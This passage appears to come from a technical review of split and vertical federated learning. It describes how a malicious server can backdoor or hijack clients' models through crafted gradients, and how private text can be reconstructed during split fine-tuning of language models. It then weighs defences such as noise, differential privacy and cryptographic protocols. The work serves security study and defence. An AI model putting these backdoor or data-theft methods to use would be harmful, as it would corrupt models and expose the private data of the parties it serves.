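Tajalli and colleagues generously assumed that the server knew the client's architecture, held the labels, and had as much data as each client, from the same distribution. They tried two attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

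In the first attack, the server runs a surrogate client on its own data, half of which contain the trigger, and combines the two losses:

L = αL_client + (1 − α)L_surrogate

The results depended strongly on the dataset and the network. On MNIST, the attack had a success rate of 100% in the best case. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it usually failed, though its success rate came close to 80% in a few settings, mostly with the cut after the first layer. In the second attack, the server used an autoencoder to convert clean embeddings into triggered ones before passing them to its own layers. This attack's success rate was close to zero in most cases.

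The formula for the combined loss may explain why the surrogate had so little effect. The surrogate's loss does not contain the innocent client's embedding h, so its derivative with respect to h is zero. The client therefore receives its honest gradient multiplied by α, a factor that Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels. The surrogate can influence the client only by changing the server's layers, so this experiment is a weak test of steering.

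Tajalli and colleagues suggest that MNIST images are so simple that the trigger survives the client's layers and activates a backdoor in the server's half, which fits this reading. Handwritten letters gave similar results, while Fashion-MNIST still resisted the attack with only five classes. Even on MNIST, the attack depended on a large trigger of 8 × 8 pixels. With a 4 × 4 trigger, the best success rate was 30%.

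They also argue from the chain rule that server-side backdoors are unlikely to work. Each weight update depends on the layer's input, so to produce the update that a triggered input would cause, the server would have to rescale the gradient by the ratio of the triggered input to the clean one, and it knows neither. This shows that the server cannot copy that update exactly, but it does not rule out other updates that would also make the model sensitive to the trigger.

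### Where the attack succeeded

*How to backdoor split learning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports high success for a steering attack with no loss of accuracy on the main task. *Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version with three stages. In the first, the client and server train normally, but between clients' turns the server freezes its own layers and uses them to train a shadow model on a small auxiliary set. In the second, the server trains the shadow model and its own layers together, without the client. In the third, it freezes both and trains the client's model on FSHA's fooling loss and the ordinary classification loss.

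The paper calls this server "semi-honest", although the server sends crafted gradients. The table gives results for a client that held the first residual block of an 18-layer network.

| Dataset | Auxiliary images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 750 or 1,250 (the paper gives both) | 92.6% | 87.5% | 97.4% |
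| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 56.1% | 51.4% | 91.2% |

On MNIST, the share of wrong predictions on the main task rose from 0.9% to 5.7%, an effect Yu, Zeng and colleagues describe as limited. A client that knew what error rate to expect could notice the increase. The attack's success rate depended on the original and target classes, and was only 52% for one pair on CIFAR-10.

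Part of the lost accuracy may come from the method itself. On MNIST, 50 of the 500 auxiliary images contained the trigger. The paper's description implies that the discriminator saw all 500. If so, a client's model could match the shadow model's distribution exactly only by giving about a tenth of its clean images the embeddings of triggered ones. The classification loss works against this, but it conflicts with the goal of matching the distribution.

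A likely reason this attack succeeded where Tajalli and colleagues' mostly failed is that Yu, Zeng and colleagues' server directly steers the client towards a model that encodes the trigger. The attacker's resources cannot explain the difference, because Yu, Zeng and colleagues assumed far less data and no knowledge of the client's model. The effect of adding layers to the client's model also supports the steering explanation. Tajalli and colleagues generally had less success when the client held more layers, as one would expect if nothing trains those layers to preserve the trigger. In *Chronic Poisoning*, by contrast, an extra residual block on the client's side raised the success rate on all four datasets.

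Because the server's layers stay fixed in the final stage, any rise in the success rate during that stage must come from the client's model. The paper plots this rate over time but gives a number only for its final value. Its value at the start of the stage would show how much of the backdoor came from steering and how much was already in the server's layers.

### A disputed comparison

*IBAS* (Xi, Peng and Tang, 2025) reran the earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, alongside one of its own. The model was 87.2% accurate without an attack. The table shows the results for a small patch and for WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the whole image.

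| Attack | Accuracy, patch | Success, patch | Accuracy, WaNet | Success, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate client | 80.40% | 11.91% | 65.28% | 2.62% |
| Autoencoder | 10.49% | 92.42% | 12.85% | 80.29% |
| *Chronic Poisoning* | 38.74% | 83.80% | 10.00% | 100% |
| *IBAS* | 86.22% | 96.92% | 84.24% | 77.85% |

A high success rate means little if the model no longer classifies accurately. With WaNet, *Chronic Poisoning* has a 100% success rate and 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as a classifier that always outputs the target class.

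With the patch, accuracy after *Chronic Poisoning* was 38.74%, compared with 88.2% in the original paper. Xi and colleagues used a different version of the network and smaller batches, but they also gave the attacker 10,000 auxiliary images, four times as many as in the original, which should have helped. For the autoencoder attack, Tajalli and colleagues originally found that accuracy barely changed and the success rate was near zero, whereas Xi and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Something in the new setup or implementation may therefore have damaged the older attacks. Xi and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, so a test by a third group would be more convincing.

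The paper gives a success rate of 96.92% in two tables and 86.92% in another for what appears to be the same experiment with the patch, so its figures also need checking.

In the IBAS attack, the server trains a copy of the client's model, called a parrot model, and passes triggered images through it. In each batch of 32, the server replaces one real embedding with one from the copy and gives it the target label. The others keep their true labels. The paper does not specify which gradient the client receives for the replaced embedding. Most of the backdoor probably forms in the server's layers, which learn from the copy's embeddings how the client's model encodes the trigger. Consistent with this, the success rate with a patch as the trigger fell to 14% when the copy had one convolutional layer and the client's model had three.

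A server may not need to touch the gradients to plant a backdoor. In *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the server trains honestly, builds a copy of the client's model from the recorded embeddings, and then adds the backdoor to its own layers. Pu and colleagues designed it this way because they expected gradient detectors to catch the steering attacks, and Erdoğan and colleagues report that SplitOut is effective against a server-side backdoor attack. Because the server can put a backdoor in its own layers, a backdoor in the complete model is not evidence that the client's half has been hijacked. Researchers could check the client's half by joining it to cleanly trained upper layers, but *Chronic Poisoning* and *IBAS* do not report such a test.

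### Split fine-tuning of language models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A company can use split learning to fine-tune a large language model on private documents. In principle, the server could steer the company's layers during this process.

Demonstrations on language models are harder to find. In their survey of this field, Liu, Wang and colleagues mark the attacks that researchers designed for language models or tested on them. FSHA is unmarked, as are two attacks meant to hide the hijacking, SplitSpy and SIA, which adds a main-task model on the server. Property inference is also unmarked, although the survey suggests targets such as an author's identity, political leaning or emotional state. The survey describes the unmarked methods only as "theoretically transferable", so the summary table that lists FSHA, SIA and SplitSpy under attacks on split fine-tuning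 does not show that anyone has carried them out there.

One marked attack, Bidirectional Semi-white-box Reconstruction (BiSR), recovers private text without steering. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to those of the public model it started from, so the attacker uses the public weights to train a network that turns embeddings back into text. The attacker then refines the result by searching for text that would produce the observed gradients.

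This suggests that steering may help an attacker less here. FSHA gives the attacker a client model that it knows how to invert, but when the client starts from a public model, the attacker already has a good approximation of the client model. Many fine-tuning methods also update only a small share of the weights. If the company's layers are frozen, the returned gradients cannot change them.

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so its labels are the input text shifted by one position. A company that sends the server its labels has therefore already given it the text, and the server needs no attack to recover it. Steering would matter mainly in the U-shaped version, where the company keeps the labels, and only if the company also trains its first layers.

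## What protects the victims besides watching gradients?

A victim can add noise to what it sends, limit what its model learns from the returned gradients, or remove private detail from its data before training. The bank can do all of this without the insurer's consent. In the published tests, however, these measures either failed to stop the attacks or made the honest model noticeably less accurate. Alternatively, the parties can use a protocol that prevents the insurer from reading the embeddings or choosing the loss. These protocols need extra servers that the parties trust, and the best-documented one made training more than a hundred times slower.

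### Embeddings that reveal less

NoPeek is a penalty that discourages the victim's model from copying its inputs into its embeddings. It uses distance correlation, which measures whether records with very different features also have very different embeddings. For a batch of records, let sᵢⱼ be the distance between the features of records i and j, and tᵢⱼ the distance between their embeddings. To centre each table of distances, subtract the average of the entry's row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table. With the centred values Sᵢⱼ and Tᵢⱼ, and sums over all pairs, the distance correlation is

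dCor = √[ Σ SᵢⱼTᵢⱼ / √(Σ Sᵢⱼ² · Σ Tᵢⱼ²) ]

It equals 1 if the embeddings keep all the distances in proportion, as 1.5x does. In a large batch, it is close to 0 if the embeddings have nothing to do with the features. The victim trains on a weighted sum of this penalty and the task loss L:

L_N = α · dCor(x, f(x)) + (1 − α) · L

The bank can compute the penalty's gradient from its own data, but the gradient of L still comes from the insurer.

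A simpler defence is to add random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every embedding. Yao and colleagues tested both defences against URVFL on MNIST.

| Defence | Setting | URVFL error | URVFL_sync error | Accuracy of honest training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0132 | 0.0127 | 99.11% |
| NoPeek | α = 0.2 | 0.0151 | 0.0143 | 97.82% |
| NoPeek | α = 0.8 | 0.0116 | 0.0135 | 97.90% |
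| NoPeek | α = 0.9 | 0.0171 | 0.0156 | 95.03% |
| NoPeek | α = 0.95 | 0.0280 | 0.0403 | 94.72% |
| NoPeek | α = 1.0 | 0.4759 | 0.4462 | 69.03% |
| Noise | σ = 0.1 | 0.0214 | 0.0161 | 98.34% |
| Noise | σ = 0.3 | 0.0252 | 0.0301 | 97.65% |
| Noise | σ = 0.5 | 0.0351 | 0.0497 | 94.84% |
| Noise | σ = 0.7 | 0.0472 | 0.0752 | 94.00% |

Up to a weight of 0.8, NoPeek lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point in most settings and had no clear effect on the attack. At 0.95, the honest model made six times as many mistakes as without the defence, yet URVFL's reconstruction error was still only 0.0280, compared with about 0.38 for a uniform grey picture. The attack failed only at a weight of 1.0, where the factor 1 − α is zero, so the victim ignores the returned gradients and its model never learns the task.

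Noise gave slightly better protection than NoPeek for the same loss of accuracy. At about 94.8% accuracy, URVFL's error was 0.0351 under noise and 0.0280 under NoPeek. Even under the strongest noise, the error was only 0.0472, which corresponds to 19 decibels. Yao and colleagues think noise affected URVFL_sync more because its discriminator has to follow a target that is still changing.

Neither defence has a formal guarantee, and an attacker who knew about them could probably do better than the table shows. NoPeek penalises embeddings that resemble the inputs, but an embedding with less resemblance can still reveal them. Suppose the bank's model turns spending of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into embeddings of 2, 4, 1 and 3. The distance correlation falls from 1 to 0.62, but anyone who knows the rule can still recover every value. The insurer can also make its gradients longer. With α at 0.95, the penalty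 has 19 times the weight of the task, so multiplying the gradients by 19 would cancel this advantage. The bank could cap the length of the gradients it accepts, but it would need to know how long an honest insurer's gradients are.

Noise has a similar weakness, because the attacker chooses the scale of the embeddings. If the target encoder computes 1.5x, noise of 0.7 leaves the decoder with a typical error of 0.7/1.5, or 0.47. If the attacker steers the bank's model towards 15x, the error falls to 0.047. The bank also sends an embedding for each customer on every pass through the data. If it draws fresh noise each time, the attacker can average these embeddings once the model has settled, and averaging 25 copies would reduce noise of 0.7 to 0.14. Yao and colleagues do not report testing either method.

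### Noise in the gradients

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a randomised computation can reveal about one person. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any output O,

Pr[M(D) = O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) = O]

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget requires more noise. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make an output at most 11% more likely. With ε = 1, it can make the output at most 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 10, at most 22,000 times as likely. A common variant adds a second number, δ, which is roughly the probability that the limit fails.

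Yao and colleagues had the victims add noise to the gradients they received, with ε between 0.1 and 10. The noise hindered the URVFL attack at ε = 0.1, but its effect weakened as ε rose. At ε = 10, the noise helped the attack, perhaps by making the victims' updates more robust. The noise also made honest training less accurate.

In this defence, ε does not measure how well the bank's data are protected, because the bank adds noise to the gradient, which the insurer computed and already knows. In the one-weight example, the bank multiplies the noisy gradient by x to update its weight. If x is 0, the weight does not change, however much noise the bank adds, so the noise cannot hide whether x is 0 or 2. The bank then sends the next embedding, wx, without noise.

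The standard method adds the noise one step later, to the weight gradients. *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks Against Differentially Private Split Learning* (Gawron and Stubbings, 2022) tested it against FSHA. The client used an off-the-shelf optimiser that caps the length of the gradients and adds Gaussian noise before updating the weights.

| Privacy budget | Training steps | FSHA's reconstructions of MNIST digits |
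|---|---|---|
| No DP | 10,000 | Successful |
| ε = 100 | 10,000 | Much less error than at ε = 10 |
| ε = 10 | 10,000 | Far less successful, but the error was still falling |
| ε = 10 | 100,000 | Very low error |
| ε = 0.5 | 100,000 | Much higher error, still falling steadily |

They conclude that differential privacy (DP) can at most delay the attack. The noise averages zero, so it makes each step less accurate without changing the direction the model moves over many steps. Their evidence supports this conclusion well at ε = 10. At ε = 0.5, they expected the attack to succeed in a longer run but did not try one.

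The comparison between 10,000 and 100,000 steps also needs care, because every extra step uses up some of the privacy budget. To keep ε at 10 for ten times as many steps, the client has to add more noise at each step. The paper does not report the noise levels, so it is unclear whether the longer run stayed within the same budget. A client could at least prevent the server from prolonging the attack indefinitely by fixing the budget in advance and stopping training when it runs out.

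Gawron and Stubbings removed all the bags from the attacker's auxiliary data for Fashion-MNIST. Without DP, the attack reconstructed some bags as shoes. With DP, the pictures were blurrier, but the bags kept their general shape. Gawron and Stubbings suggest that the noise may have had a regularising effect, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. This would be consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that weak noise can help an attacker.

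Even when the client applies DP correctly, it fails here because it only limits what the finished weights reveal about whether a particular person was in the training data. The client also sends f(x) for every person, and DP training does not limit what this embedding reveals. A bank could train its model with a very small ε, end up with the rule 1.5x, and then send each customer's spending in a form that the insurer can read. Gawron and Stubbings argue more generally that FSHA only requires the client's model to be able to learn, which any useful form of DP has to allow.

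The bank can avoid the problem by not training on returned gradients. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri et al., 2026) describes a version of VFL in which the passive parties keep their pre-trained bottom models frozen and only the top model is trained. An insurer cannot steer a frozen model, although it could still run a passive attack on any embeddings it can read. How well this works depends on how well the pre-trained model suits the task. Good general-purpose models exist for images, but a bank might have to train one on a task of its own, such as predicting loan defaults, and that model could discard information that helps predict insurance claims.

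### Noise and compression in the inputs

The bank can also use local differential privacy (LDP), in which each party randomises its own records before they enter the bottom model. The definition is the same as above, except that D and D′ are now any two possible values of a single record. An insurer that sees the randomised record cannot be sure which value produced it.

Unlike the other kinds of noise, LDP gives a guarantee that holds against a malicious insurer. Jin and colleagues explain that no later computation can weaken a DP guarantee, which is known as the post-processing property. If the bank randomises each record once and uses only the noisy copy from then on, every embedding it sends is computed from that copy, so the guarantee holds whatever gradients the insurer returns and however long it keeps returning them. The guarantee weakens if the bank draws new noise in every round,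 because the insurer can then combine many noisy copies of the same record. Noise on the embeddings could offer a similar guarantee if the bank capped their size, matched the noise to the cap and counted every embedding it sent against the privacy budget.

Jeter and colleagues tested BitRand, an LDP method that randomises the bits encoding the data, against the AIN and AGN attacks. On MNIST, the honest model's accuracy began to fall at ε = 10 and fell sharply when ε was below 8. AGN began to fail only when ε was 9 or less. The bank would therefore have to choose an ε between about 8 and 9 to impede the attack without losing much accuracy.

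CIFAR-10 had no such range. To keep the model's accuracy above 90%, the victim needed an ε of about 9, and at that level the reconstructions were blurry but still recognisable. On the census data, the attacks became much less accurate at an ε of about 8. Jeter and colleagues could not measure how much the defence hurt the honest model's performance on that data, because the dataset has no labels to predict.

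The formal guarantee at these settings is weak. With ε = 9, what the victim sends can shift an attacker's odds by a factor of up to about 8,100. An insurer that put the odds against a customer being a gambler at 1,000 to 1 could end up with odds of 8 to 1 in favour. The budget also probably applies to each feature separately, because a budget for the whole record would let the attacker distinguish only about 8,100 possible photographs, which seems too few for even a blurry reconstruction. Budgets for separate features add up, so 12 features with an ε of 9 each would have a total of 108, which is almost no limit at all. The protection in these experiments came from the effect of the noise on AIN and AGN, and a better attack might overcome it.

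Gawron and Stubbings instead tried compressing the inputs, faces from CelebA, with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few directions in which the data vary most. The model was meant to predict whether the person was a man or a woman. With two or four components, FSHA's reconstructions no longer showed who the celebrities were, though some distinctive features could still reveal a person's identity.

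Compressing the bottom model's input also protects against any gradient, because the model cannot reveal details that it never receives. But compression does not protect the details that remain, which have to include anything that helps the model predict the label. Gawron and Stubbings warn that an attacker could still infer sensitive properties and that the compressed data may not produce a useful model. They do not report their classifier's accuracy after compression. For a bank that knows what the task is, the simplest equivalent is to leave out columns that the task doesn't need.

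Jeter and colleagues also consider two precautions that do not require noise. A victim could avoid training on public records, because AIN's attacker may already know them, or reveal as little as possible about how its data are distributed, because AGN relies on that information. They think neither precaution is reliable, because an attacker may learn both the records and the distribution from other sources.

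### Why encrypted messages are not enough

Pasquini and colleagues argue that only cryptographic techniques can make learning on shared data secure, but not every such technique stops this attack. Ordinary encryption protects the embeddings and gradients from outsiders in transit between the bank and the insurer. It doesn't protect them from the insurer, which is the intended recipient. The insurer can decrypt the embeddings, compute whatever loss it likes, encrypt the crafted gradients and send them back.

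Homomorphic encryption goes further by letting a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read it. Encryption doesn't help if the insurer holds the key, but if the bank holds it, the insurer can't read the embeddings, so it can't decode them or train a discriminator on them.

Khan, Budzys and Michalas (2024), in *Make Split, not Hijack*, review earlier work on split learning with homomorphic encryption and report that the encryption greatly increased training time even when the server ran only a single layer. In one such protocol, the gradients that the client sent to the server also leaked information about the client's data. A later protocol reduced this leak, but it was still slow and still left only one layer on the server.

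U-shaped split learning does not solve the problem either, because the server still receives the embeddings and can replace the gradient. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, it also doubles the amount of data exchanged. The bank cannot use this method anyway because it has no labels.

### Splitting the server

Khan and colleagues divide the server's work between two independent servers, so that neither can read the embeddings. They use function secret sharing, which splits a function F into two keys, F₀ and F₁. Each key on its own reveals nothing about F, but for any input z,

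F₀(z) + F₁(z) = F(z)

The client computes its embedding h as usual, adds a random mask r, and sends z = h + r to both servers. The keys account for the mask, so the servers can compute the next layer's output without knowing h or r. The servers use this method for the activation functions, and for the dense layers they use Beaver triples, sets of random numbers prepared in advance that let them multiply values neither can see.

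The next table compares this protocol with ordinary split learning and with AriaNN, an earlier system that applies function secret sharing to the whole network. Khan and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST for ten passes through the data, and each row shows the most accurate run.

| Method | Training time | Data exchanged in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split learning | 1.4 minutes | 667 MB | 99.29% |
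| Two servers, with the client's layers unencrypted | 192 minutes | 1,336 MB | 97.26% |
| AriaNN | 1,272 minutes | 3,864 MB | 97.29% |

The protocol was much faster than AriaNN but took 135 times as long as ordinary split learning. The share of wrong predictions also rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. The figures for data exchanged leave out the keys that the parties need in advance, which add 0.12 MB per batch, or about 560 MB over the training run. By the same calculation, AriaNN's keys add about 49 GB.

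Khan and colleagues claim to have proved that the protocol is secure against FSHA, but their proof assumes a semi-honest attacker who controls one of the two servers, whereas FSHA's attacker is malicious. The proof shows that one key does not reveal the function behind it, and they do not report running FSHA against the protocol.

The protocol probably does stop FSHA in its published form, because a malicious server would not know the embeddings and so could not compute the discriminator's slope at them or decode them. The server could still tamper with its share of the gradient, which would change the gradient the client receives. This could disrupt training, but the server could not steer the client towards a known target as FSHA does.

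All of this depends on the two servers not pooling the information they hold. If the insurer ran one, the bank would have to trust the operator of the other never to cooperate with the insurer.

In Jin and colleagues' design, the insurer no longer receives the bank's embeddings or computes the loss. Both parties split their embeddings into shares for three servers, which jointly compute the loss and the gradients using secure multiparty computation, a way of computing on data that no single participant can see. The servers add DP noise to everything they release. In the version that also trains the bottom models, each party receives a noisy gradient for the whole batch and estimates its customers' individual gradients from it.

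The parties run their own bottom models without encryption, which greatly reduces the overhead. Jin and colleagues say this makes it possible to train an 18-layer residual network, which was previously infeasible with end-to-end multiparty computation. Their method's accuracy was competitive on CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters for a wide range of ε.

The security proof again assumes that everyone follows the protocol and that no more than one of the three servers is corrupt. Jin and colleagues justify this by arguing that companies have more to lose from legal action and damage to their reputation than they could gain by cheating. That argument is weaker for crafted gradients because they are hard to detect. Jin and colleagues add that developers could replace the building blocks with versions that are secure against malicious servers, but their work uses the semi-honest versions.

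Even malicious-secure servers would guarantee only that the computation was correct, and could not check whether the insurer's inputs were true. The insurer could submit false labels, such as how much customers gamble instead of whether they filed a claim, and the bank's model would then learn to encode gambling. However, the insurer would already have to know how much some customers gamble, and it would see the results only through the predictions and the noisy releases.

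### Proving that a gradient is honest

Another approach lets the insurer see the embeddings but makes it prove that it computed the gradients correctly. A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. A zk-SNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs*, propose that both the client and the server attach such proofs to their messages. They say that this would protect clients against a server that deliberately manipulates the gradients. But the calculation that their proof covers is

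W′ = W + K · U

where W and W′ are the old and new values of a shared vector, U is a participant's private contribution and K is its weight. The proof shows that the participant did this sum correctly. It does not show how the participant obtained U.

Suppose the old value is 0.5, the weight is 0.1 and the contribution is −2. The proof confirms that the new value is 0.3. In the one-weight example, the honest and crafted gradients were both −2, so the proof would be valid for either. The design also relies on a trusted outside party to generate the proofs and another to check them, though Alaa and colleagues note that participants with enough computing power could generate their own proofs after the initial setup.

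A useful proof would have to include the loss. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes proofs of training that cover the calculation of the gradients and the update of the model. They end with a commitment to the new weights, which is a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For the bank, the insurer would first have to commit to its labels y, its own features a, its top model's weights ψ and its bottom model's weights φ. In every round, it would then prove that

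gᵢ = ∂L/∂hᵢ, with ŷᵢ = F(uᵢ, hᵢ; ψ) and uᵢ = f_a(aᵢ; φ)

where f_a is the insurer's bottom model and L is the agreed loss. It would also have to prove that it used the same loss to update ψ and φ. The insurer's own features and bottom model belong in the statement because it could otherwise invent a new uᵢ in each round and use it to influence the gradient.

Such a proof should rule out FSHA, AGN and URVFL. All three update their discriminator with one loss and compute the victim's gradients from an opposing one, so the attacker could not prove that both the update and the gradients came from L. AIN uses the same loss for both, but that loss measures reconstruction error and would not match the agreed task. The proof would not detect false labels or prevent a passive attack on honestly trained embeddings. The bank would also have to know the task and the type of model, which the insurer doesn't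 currently have to disclose.

Recent work on verification in this field mostly checks the data parties. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, 2025) presents an audit that lets the party with the task check whether a data party has tampered with its part of the predictions. If the data party tampers with more than 5.4% of them, the audit detects it with a probability of 99.99%, without slowing the service. In *ZORRO* (2025), split-learning clients use zero-knowledge proofs to show the server that they have checked their models for poisoning. Both systems protect the insurer's side, but the bank needs proof that the insurer is using the agreed loss.

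Gawron and Stubbings suggest that every party run a certified version of the training code in a secure computing environment. The bank would then rely on the certified code to compute the agreed loss instead of checking each gradient, but it would have to trust whoever certifies the code and provides the environment. They did not build or test such a system. They also recommend using the finished model only where the data owners trust whoever receives its outputs, for instance by letting each owner apply the model to its own data. The bank can't do this in ordinary VFL, because it must send the insurer another embedding for every prediction.
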